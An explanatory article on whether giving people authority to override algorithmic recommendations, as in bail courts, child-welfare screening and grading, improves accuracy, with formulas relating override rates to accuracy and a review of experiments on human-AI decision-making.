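# Human override of automated decisions: does the authority to overrule an algorithm improve outcomes when the overseer does not understand it?

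## What does it mean to have the power to override an algorithm?

Human override of automated decisions means that an institution lets an algorithm recommend or make a decision and gives a person the power, sometimes the duty, to change it. Judges setting bail, child-welfare screeners, hiring managers and doctors reading scans with diagnostic software all work this way. Governments increasingly write this arrangement into law as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight and found that they rarely cite evidence that it provides the intended protection.

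A bail decision shows most of what the power to override an algorithm involves. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the report that bail judges receive in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. It rates the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest before trial. In the example the paper reproduces, the defendant scores 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest, and the algorithm recommends release on condition of reporting in person to the pretrial services agency. The report also says that the defendant is homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. An agency officer urges the judge to be harsher than the algorithm, citing a threat to victims, witnesses or the community, signs of mental illness, and the defendant's existing pretrial release for similar charges.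 The judge is free to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Judges there generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and usually lasts less than five minutes.

A judge who detained this defendant would have made an *override*, a decision by an authorised person that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. In this city it was 18% overall, 12% for recommendations to release and 54% for recommendations to detain. An override is *corrective* if it replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and *harmful* if it replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision. The notes on homelessness and mental illness are *private information*, meaning facts about a case that are available to the reviewer but not to the algorithm. Private information need not be secret, and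 these notes are on the same page as the scores.

A person can override a system only if it makes a recommendation, and not every system does. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts that in the spring of 2011, judges in Kentucky learned whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk but got no advice on what to do about it. That June, the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. From then on, a judge who demanded money from a moderate-risk defendant was overriding a recommendation, although the risk score had not changed.

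### Where the person stands

In the bail court, the person makes the decision with advice from the algorithm. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screens reports of child neglect and abuse in the same way. A tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and the county documents that Green quotes give supervisors full discretion over which reports to investigate.

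Elsewhere the system produces the decision itself, and a person must examine it before it takes effect. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) set up a small version of this in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, with a language model marking student tests. The researchers told participants that university regulations required a human check, and gave them 20 minutes to go over 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. A marker who does nothing lets the machine's grade stand, unlike a judge, who must act for there to be any decision.

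A person may also review a decision only after it has taken effect and somebody has objected. Online platforms in the European Union moderate content this way. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), software may make the first decision, and qualified staff review it afterwards. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to request human intervention after a machine has made a decision about them. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use the right. Reviewers also see few of the mistakes that benefit the person concerned, because people rarely complain about those. In the bail court, for example, a complaints system might bring wrongful detentions to review but not wrongful releases.

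*Mandatory review* is a rule that a person must examine an automated output, either before it takes effect or when an affected person demands a review. Laws differ on what makes such a review meaningful, but every arrangement described here gives someone the power to reject the output.

### Authority and what it leaves out

The power to override an algorithm is *formal authority*, the recognised right to make or change the final decision, whatever the reviewer knows about the model. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes this right from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, and argues that the structure of information determines who holds real authority. By this argument, a bail judge who knows only a defendant's score keeps the right to decide, but much of the effective control passes to whoever designed the score.

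A reviewer needs more than the right to overrule an algorithm, and an institution can grant that right without providing anything else. Most obviously, the reviewer needs time. The reviewer also needs private information, which the algorithm lacks, and that information has to help predict the outcome. Angelova and colleagues count the officer's aggravating factors as private information that may help predict misconduct. They also include facts such as whether the local football team won that week, which a judge knows but which has no bearing on what the defendant will do.

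Skill at the task is harder to observe, because judges depart from recommendations for two different reasons. A judge may want to release more people than the tool's designers did, which is a policy preference and is not evidence of how good her judgement is. Or she may think a particular defendant is riskier than the score implies, which is a prediction that can be better or worse than the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues isolate skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They take the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again under the judge's decisions, and subtract the same share under the algorithm's. A positive difference means that the judge's discretion has made decisions less accurate.

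Judges' motives also affect how they use their power to override. McKay points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when she releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off rose by 30–40% when Kentucky's legislature added its recommendation (McKay's article gives 50%). Albright's interpretation is that some of the blame for a bad release could now fall on the legislature. Elections seem to affect judges in a similar way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal shortly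 after it, although their formal authority had not changed.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make the best-known attempt to organize these requirements. They treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does a workplace that ignores her objections as a matter of course. Sterz and colleagues call such things pseudo-options.
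- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and carry it through. Somebody watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles on a shift so dull that no normal person could stay attentive does not have it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions tool and overwrites its high rankings of applicants of colour may meet every other condition and still fail here.

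The first three together, in their account, make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. It follows that an institution is wrong to hold a reviewer morally responsible for a failure if the reviewer lacked causal power or epistemic access. People in the role may feel this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

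The four conditions are a definition rather than an empirical finding, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold for "sufficient" knowledge open because it varies with the setting. For a reviewer who does not understand the model, meeting the definition depends almost entirely on epistemic access. In the bail case, knowing which action would reduce the risk is nearly the same as knowing when the recommendation is wrong, and it is doubtful that such a reviewer can know this. The condition identifies this difficulty but does not specify what kind of knowledge would resolve it.

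### What there is to understand

"Understanding the model" can mean at least four things, and a reviewer may have one without the others.

The overseer may know how often the algorithm is right. She can know this without understanding how it works, yet people in charge of real systems have lacked even this knowledge. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

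An overseer may know which inputs the algorithm uses. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city were trained in the scoring system and can look up the complete list of factors. This knowledge helps them avoid counting the same fact twice. The officer in the example supported a harsher decision partly because the defendant was already on pretrial release, but the tool already uses pretrial release status to compute its scores. A judge who knows this can see that the officer's point may add little, while the signs of mental illness are new information. The double count could be large. In Kentucky's 2011 tool, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points out of a possible 24, and a judge who saw only the words "moderate risk" could not tell whether the score included those 7 points.

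The overseer may have an explanation of a single output, such as why a defendant scored 4 and not 2. With a points system, anyone can work this out by adding up the points. With a more complex model, the explanation usually has to come from separate software, and it may not accurately reflect how the model produced the score.

Or she may know which kinds of case the model tends to get wrong, and in which direction. This knowledge bears most directly on overriding, because anyone who overrides the model on grounds of accuracy is claiming that it got that case wrong. Participants in the study by Faas and colleagues came to a similar view on their own. Many began by checking every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved points with the model's strengths and weaknesses in mind. Knowing the model's overall accuracy is no substitute, because a reviewer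 who knows that a tool errs in one case out of five still doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

The bail judges therefore know a good deal about their algorithm. They know its inputs and could reconstruct a score by hand. But neither their training nor the list of factors establishes whether they know where it fails.

### Better than what?

Suppose a court handles 1,000 cases, with all numbers here invented. A judge working alone would decide 300 of them wrongly, the algorithm alone would decide 200 wrongly, and a judge who sees the algorithm's advice and is free to overrule it would decide 240 wrongly. Has the power to override improved outcomes?

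The judge and the algorithm together make 60 fewer errors than the judge alone. Because the judge had the final say in both conditions, this comparison tests the advice, which bears on whether the court should have adopted the tool. The combination makes 40 more errors than the algorithm alone, and this difference measures the effect of the power to override, since without it every recommendation would have stood. The 40 extra errors are the harmful overrides minus the corrective ones, for instance 90 minus 50. The most demanding standard is *complementarity*, in which person and algorithm together do better than either alone. In this court, that would take fewer than 200 errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it synergy and rank it above two easier goals, taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. The ranking makes sense because a reviewer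 can catch many errors and still do damage by overruling recommendations that were right.

Evidence that a tool predicts well does not settle any of these comparisons. In reviewing the research on courts, Dyevre (2026, *Man and machine*) therefore separates the questions of how well algorithms predict, how they compare with judges, and how the two perform together.

Errors are hard to count because an outcome can be observed only for some decisions, a problem known as *selective labels*. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solve part of this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, and saw the algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge errs by releasing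 somebody on a signature who then misbehaves, which is observable, or by demanding cash from somebody who would have behaved anyway, which is not. The number of people in the second group equals the number who would have behaved if released on a signature, minus the number who were released that way and did behave. The first number is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same on average with and without the recommendation, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. This method does not fully work for the algorithm alone, and Ben-Michael and colleagues can only calculate upper and lower bounds.

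The same trial shows why disagreement is different from override. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases where the judge had not seen it. The override rate, which counts only cases where the judge had seen the recommendation, was 24.5%.

The conclusion depended on the baseline. The recommendations did not measurably change the judge's error rate, so the tool showed no benefit over the judge deciding alone. But the judge made fewer errors on missed court dates and new violent crime than the recommendations would have produced on their own, so discretion improved on the algorithm for those outcomes. Angelova and colleagues also used the algorithm alone as the baseline and found that 90% of judges in the city they studied did worse than it.

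Reviewers can be too ready to accept an algorithm's output or too ready to reject it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. It lets wrong recommendations through, and Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, which leads to harmful overrides. The two tendencies can occur together. In the studies that Green reviews, people discount accurate recommendations and also rely on inaccurate ones.

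## How are override rates and accuracy related?

In the invented court of 1,000 cases, the judge made 140 overrides, 50 of them corrective and 90 harmful, and accuracy fell by four percentage points. If 90 had been corrective and 50 harmful, the override rate would still have been 14%, but accuracy would have risen by four points. When a decision has only two possible answers, the change in accuracy depends on both the override rate and the share of overrides that are corrective.

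Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of its right recommendations that she overrides. With only two answers, rejecting the wrong one always produces the right one. The final decision is therefore right if the algorithm was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the algorithm was wrong and she overrode it:

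joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The override rate, *r*, is the sum of harmful and corrective overrides:

*r* = *af* + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting *a* from joint accuracy leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, the corrective overrides minus the harmful ones. This is positive only if

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a recommendation is correct. If the algorithm is right nine times out of ten, those odds are nine to one, so the reviewer improves the court's accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

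*Override precision*, *p*, is the share of overrides that are corrective. Each corrective override adds a right decision and each harmful one removes one, so at an override rate of *r*, accuracy changes by *rp* − *r*(1 − *p*), or *r*(2*p* − 1). Overriding improves accuracy if more than half of the overrides are corrective. The override rate only determines the size of the gain or loss, so if a reviewer's precision is below one half, accuracy falls further the more often she overrides.

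### The same rate with different results

Reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects on accuracy. For example, say Ines and Paul each review 1,000 recommendations from an algorithm that is 90% accurate, and each overrides 95 of them. Ines overrides 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones, which raises accuracy to 90.5%. Paul overrides 20 of the wrong ones and 75 of the right ones, which lowers it to 84.5%.

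| Reviewer | Algorithm's accuracy | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Override precision | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 53% | 90.5% |
| Paul | 90% | 20% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 21% | 84.5% |
| Ines, better algorithm | 98% | 50% | 5% | 5.9% | 17% | 94.1% |

In the last row, Ines reviews an algorithm that is 98% accurate. She is still ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but that ratio now has to exceed 49, up from 9, for her review to help. She corrects 10 errors and makes 49 new ones. With her skills, she helps only if the algorithm is less than about 91% accurate. Her employer could easily miss the harm because joint accuracy rises from 90.5% to 94.1% after the upgrade. Only a comparison with the new algorithm working alone would show that her review lowers accuracy by 3.9 points.

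Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the range of accuracy that a given override rate allows. If an algorithm is 70% accurate and people override 30% of its recommendations, joint accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. The override rate alone can show that overrides lowered accuracy, but only if it exceeds twice the algorithm's error rate, because corrective overrides cannot outnumber the algorithm's errors. For an algorithm that is 90% accurate, this limit is 20%. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain, which can have improved accuracy only if more than 27% of those recommendations were wrong.

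If a reviewer overrides at random, her catch rate equals her false override rate, and accuracy changes by *f*(1 − 2*a*), where *f* is the share of recommendations she overrides and *a* is the algorithm's accuracy. This change is negative whenever the algorithm is right more than half the time. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, randomly overriding 30% of the recommendations of a 70%-accurate algorithm reduces expected accuracy to 58%. Telling reviewers to override such an algorithm more often will therefore reduce accuracy if they cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Over a small number of cases, though, a reviewer who overrides at random may look useful by luck. If she randomly overrides five of 100 recommendations from a 60%-accurate algorithm, she has about a 31% chance of beating it.

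Real experiments also show that the override rate is a poor guide to accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues recalculated the results of an experiment by Liu and colleagues on different kinds of explanation. In one condition, participants overrode 14.1% of recommendations, but fewer than a third of those overrides corrected an error (4.1% of all recommendations). Participants were slightly more likely to override a right recommendation than a wrong one (about 15% against 13%). In an earlier experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants who saw no explanations overrode about 40% of recommendations, yet were around two percentage points more accurate than the algorithm. The two experiments used different tasks and algorithms, so this does not show that more overriding is better.

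A low override rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because a reviewer who checks everything and agrees with everything has a rate of zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases where the person and the algorithm would have disagreed. In the Dane County trial, seeing the recommendation cut the judge's disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. Assuming that seeing it never led the judge to disagree when they would otherwise have agreed, the judge switched to the recommendation in only about a fifth of the cases where they would have disagreed.

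Chance also makes it hard to judge a single override by its outcome. Suppose a judge detains a defendant who had a 10% chance of missing court, and he would in fact have missed it. The override counts as corrective, even though it was a poor decision given the odds. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore distinguishes reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy, meaning whether the person deferred when the algorithm could be expected to do better. Luck mostly averages out over thousands of cases, so the distinction matters more when a single decision is under review, as in a disciplinary hearing.

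### Unequal costs and more than two answers

The formulas so far treat every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that a court considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention. Overriding a recommendation to release prevents a wrongful release if the judge is right and causes a wrongful detention if she is wrong. Such overrides are worthwhile if more than 20% of them are corrective, because one success makes up for four failures. When the judge overrides a recommendation to detain, the harms are reversed, so more than 80% have to be corrective. In general, if a harmful override does harm *h* and a corrective one prevents harm *s*, the break-even precision is *h*/(*h* + *s*), and the court has to check it separately for each type of recommendation.

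A reviewer with low precision can be worth having when missed errors do more harm than false alarms. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that when dispensing medicines, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a missed error can lead to the wrong pill being dispensed. The two kinds of error are harder to weigh when they harm different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that a default mainly hurts the lender, while refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it mainly hurts the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses will therefore approve of some overrides that applicants would consider harmful.

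Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another way to weight errors, the F-score, a standard machine learning measure that can treat accepting a wrong recommendation as worse than overriding a right one. The F-score is poorly suited to bail decisions because accepting a wrong recommendation may mean either a wrongful release or a wrongful detention, and it weights both equally.

When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can be right to reject a recommendation and still replace it with something wrong. A person checking a machine's marks may see that 3 out of 5 is too generous and change it to 1 when the answer deserved 2. If *q* is the chance that the replacement for a wrong recommendation is right, joint accuracy becomes

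*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*cq*

Suppose Ines finds the right replacement for 80% of the errors she catches. With the 90%-accurate algorithm, she still catches 50 errors but corrects only 40, and she still spoils 45 right answers, so accuracy falls to 89.5%. Overrides improve accuracy only if corrective ones outnumber harmful ones. Precision above one half is no longer enough to ensure this, because some overrides replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also ignores the size of errors, although a mark that is one point out does less damage than one that is three points out.

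### Skill and readiness to override

Ines and Paul override equally often but differ in how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to describe such differences. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and here the signal is an error by the algorithm. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can detect errors, and *response bias* is their tendency to report one, given the evidence they perceive. Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well people detect unfair outputs.

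The usual model assumes that every output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, *d′*, as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer overrides whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. If both groups follow normal curves of equal width, Ines has a *d′* of about 1.6 and Paul about 0.5. Training that only made Paul more willing to override would lower his threshold without changing his *d′*.

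Different thresholds for overriding can produce the same accuracy. If Ines became very reluctant to override, catching about six of the 100 errors and spoiling fewer than one right answer, joint accuracy would be 90.5%, the same as when she catches 50 and spoils 45. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of a decision aid can change how much evidence people demand without changing their accuracy, and that expertise in the subject did not protect people from this effect.

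A reviewer is most accurate when she overrides only the recommendations that are more likely wrong than right. If the algorithm is 90% accurate, the odds start at nine to one that its recommendation is right, so her evidence must be more than nine times as probable if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. Ines overrides too readily. If she followed this rule, she would make fewer than half as many overrides, correcting about 30 errors and overturning about 14 right answers, for an accuracy of about 91.6%. If missing an error does more harm than overturning a right answer, she should lower the threshold in proportion.

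*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies the theory to judging the case itself rather than to detecting the algorithm's errors. An ideal reviewer deciding whether a signal is present needs less evidence to say "yes" when the system has raised an alert than when it has not. So the best override rate may be quite different for "yes" and "no" recommendations, and an average over both hides this.

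Rare errors are hard to catch partly because of these odds. With the algorithm that is 98% accurate, Ines would need evidence 49 times as probable under an error as under a right answer before overriding. If her sensitivity stayed the same, the most accurate policy would have her make about two overrides in 1,000 cases and catch one of the 20 errors, raising accuracy to roughly 98.05%. Given how little she can tell from the evidence, she is right to accept nearly everything, though an outsider might see this as automation bias. To catch more errors, she would have to tolerate many harmful overrides or have a higher *d′*. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. A better algorithm may well leave the errors that are hardest to see.

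People also become less vigilant when targets are rare. Researchers who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers changed only how common the targets were. Earlier researchers attributed this mainly to people needing more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets changes little. People also stop searching sooner. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

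The effect may not carry over unchanged from searching images to overseeing an algorithm. It seems to depend heavily on feedback. In several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared only when people learned whether they had been right, and so learned how rare the targets were. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes show the opposite effect and count more borderline items as targets. A reviewer who never learns how her cases ended might therefore respond to a very good algorithm by objecting to trivial things.

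### What an organisation's records leave out

For a yes-or-no decision, an organisation that knows its override rate, the algorithm's accuracy and the joint accuracy of algorithm and overseer can work out how often overrides correct errors, how often they introduce them, and how often the overseer misses them. Corrective overrides, as a share of all cases, are half the sum of the override rate and the change in accuracy (joint accuracy minus the algorithm's). The override rate is easy to get from a log, but the two accuracies are usually harder to get because outcomes are observed only for some decisions, a problem known as selective labels.

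D'Amour once advised a company that wanted to improve its small loans with machine learning. When loan officers had approved an application that the software would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. It couldn't check the applications that officers had refused and the software would have approved, because no loan had been made. For the same reason, an officer's override can eventually be checked if the officer approved a loan against the software's advice, but not if the officer refused one.

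This problem affects much of the evidence. The figures for the mid-Atlantic bail court imply that more than half of the judges' overrides went against a recommendation to release, and the court cannot check whether the overrides that kept a defendant in jail were right. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) explains that police officers have the same problem, because they learn whether somebody was carrying contraband only if they search him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever decisions screen people in or out, including hiring. It also affects accepted recommendations. If the software recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer agrees, nobody learns whether the recommendation was right, so the lender does not know the algorithm's accuracy or the officer's catch rate.

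Estimating the missing outcomes from similar people who were released or given loans can be unreliable, because the reviewer may have treated them differently for a good reason that the records don't show. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of a defendant's demeanour. Judges may be more likely to release people who seem responsible, and those people may also be more likely to appear in court. Defendants who look alike in the records can then carry different risks. This kind of private information is also the best reason to let a person override an algorithm.

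*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which fills in a bad outcome for cases that many decision-makers consistently reject. This may help train a model, but it cannot measure override precision because it assumes the reviewers were right. Studies of bail have instead used the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency.

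Without something of this kind, an organisation can only calculate upper and lower limits for override precision. Suppose a lender's officers override its software 100 times. In 40 cases they approve a loan against the software's advice, and 30 of those borrowers repay. In the other 60 they refuse a loan that the software would have approved. Override precision is 30% if all 60 applicants would have repaid and 90% if all 60 would have defaulted, so the lender cannot tell from its records whether the overrides made its decisions better or worse.

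## In experiments, do people with the final say beat the algorithm alone?

Experiments use cases with known answers, so they avoid the missing outcomes that keep a lender from evaluating its loan officers. Some people decide alone, others decide with an algorithm's advice, and the researcher scores everyone, including the algorithm, on the same cases. Advice usually makes people more accurate. But when the algorithm is more accurate than people deciding alone, people with the final say tend to do worse than the algorithm alone.

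For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen built two risk models from real records and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one experiment, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant judged 40 people on a scale from 0% to 100%. One group did not see the model's prediction. Five other groups saw it in different forms, for instance as a pre-filled answer they could change, or only after giving their own estimate.

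Participants earned more for better predictions. Each prediction scored 1 minus the squared gap between the estimate and what happened, so a perfect prediction scored 1 and answering 50% every time scored 0.75. Advice reliably improved scores in four of its five forms, but in the pretrial experiment the average participant still scored 0.768, while the model scored 0.803. The participants' average includes the roughly one in six who saw no advice, but those who saw it must also have scored below the model on average. Otherwise, the rest would have had to score about 0.59 or less, far worse than answering 50% every time. Answering 30% for every defendant would also have beaten the average participant, with a score of about 0.78, because 32.3% of defendants in the sample missed court or were rearrested.

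Green and Chen also found that participants could not judge their own accuracy or the model's, and did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it was performing.

### The pooled result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 such experiments, with 370 effect sizes. The experiments come from 74 papers, chosen from 5,126 found in a search covering January 2020 to June 2023. Each of the 74 reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results bear directly on overriding.

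Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 0.64 figure may be too high, since there were signs that studies showing a gain over unaided people were more likely to be published. There were no signs of such bias in the 0.23 figure.

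The average combines gains and losses, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, outperforming the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations. Institutions usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, which is the situation where giving people the final say tended to reduce accuracy.

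Two tasks from one study in the collection show the split. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Overriding an algorithm that is 73% accurate improves results only if people are more than 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The bird classifiers were well above that ratio, and must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the tasks also differ in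 the evidence available. A bird's markings are visible in the picture, while nothing in a hotel review settles whether the writer stayed there.

The pooled figures are a weaker guide to newer systems. The search for studies ended in mid-2023, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, usually with a suggested answer in front of them. Only about 10% came from tasks such as writing or making images, where people and algorithms together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. If giving people the final say still reduces accuracy when the algorithm outperforms them, it will do so more often as algorithms overtake people at more tasks. But reviewers may be in a different position when a system can point to its evidence than when it only gives a label. The results also varied greatly, and nearly 98% of the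 variation in the stricter comparison came from something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular system.

### Three experiments from 2026

Three recent experiments with language models did not find the large loss that the pooled result would predict for a stronger AI. The table lists them with the two older tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and the final say |
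|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Questions on which the model was unsure (Xu and colleagues) | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Quiz questions (Gor and colleagues) | 42.8% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Legal checks in debt cases (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The least encouraging study is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which gave 420 lay participants and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, questions ranging from graduate-level science to whether a chatbot was deceiving its user. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the participants right on only 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between the two would have added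 only about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. Choosing based on how confident each side was added 0.4 points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They scored 17.4 points higher than unaided people on the questions the model got right and 5.3 points higher on those it got wrong, though the second difference may be due to chance.

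They still matched the model's accuracy, mainly because it was right on only 46 of these 122 questions, so they had few right answers to lose by rejecting its answers. If people rejected answers at the same rates across the full set (39% of the model's wrong answers and 23% of its right ones), accuracy would fall by almost four points, even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one.

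In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), people with the final say did much better than the AI systems that advised them. The study was a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players in nine teams. On the questions that tested advice, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Picking the better of the two AIs on every question, which nobody could do in practice, would have given 77.6%.

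That is also slightly more than the 81.2% of questions on which the team or either AI started with the right answer. The teams can only have exceeded that share because in 5.5% of cases discussion produced an answer that nobody had proposed. Teams abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time.

The result needs some discounting because the organisers had the questions written so that people and the AI would make up for each other's weaknesses. Two other problems affect the gain over people alone but don't explain the gain over the AI. The first answer didn't count towards the score, so players may not have tried their hardest on it, and no comparison group reconsidered its answers without the AI.

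*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to real institutional review. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court staff must check that a company claiming a debt has met a list of legal requirements, such as suing in time. The researchers built an assistant that judges whether each of seven requirements is met and cites the passages it relied on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those who had it were 5.3 points more accurate and about a quarter faster.

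The students with the assistant also caught most of its mistakes, although they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. They were about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, averaged over the seven requirements. Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant, so the trial is good evidence that the advice helped but only weak evidence that giving students the final say did.

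### Why some combinations gain and others lose

Relative skill explains the results for the bird pictures and the hotel reviews, but not for the quiz. The quiz players did much worse than the AI on their own but still improved on its performance by a wide margin. This was possible because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. A player who cannot recall a name may see at once that a suggested name fits the clues. When players didn't know the answer and only one of the two AIs was right, they chose the right one 83.3% of the time.

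The law students had a similar advantage, because reading a highlighted sentence is much quicker than finding it in a case file that averaged about 55 pages. The assistant helped most where the work was mainly searching. It cut errors by 62% in checking whether the documents supported the balance claimed, but by only 5% in checking whether two specified documents agreed. For that check, the students already knew where to look, and they did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

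People can catch an algorithm's wrong suggestions only if they check them. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions worked well when they pointed participants to the relevant part of a long text. But on tedious questions, a wrong suggestion could lead people to skip reasoning they might have got right on their own.

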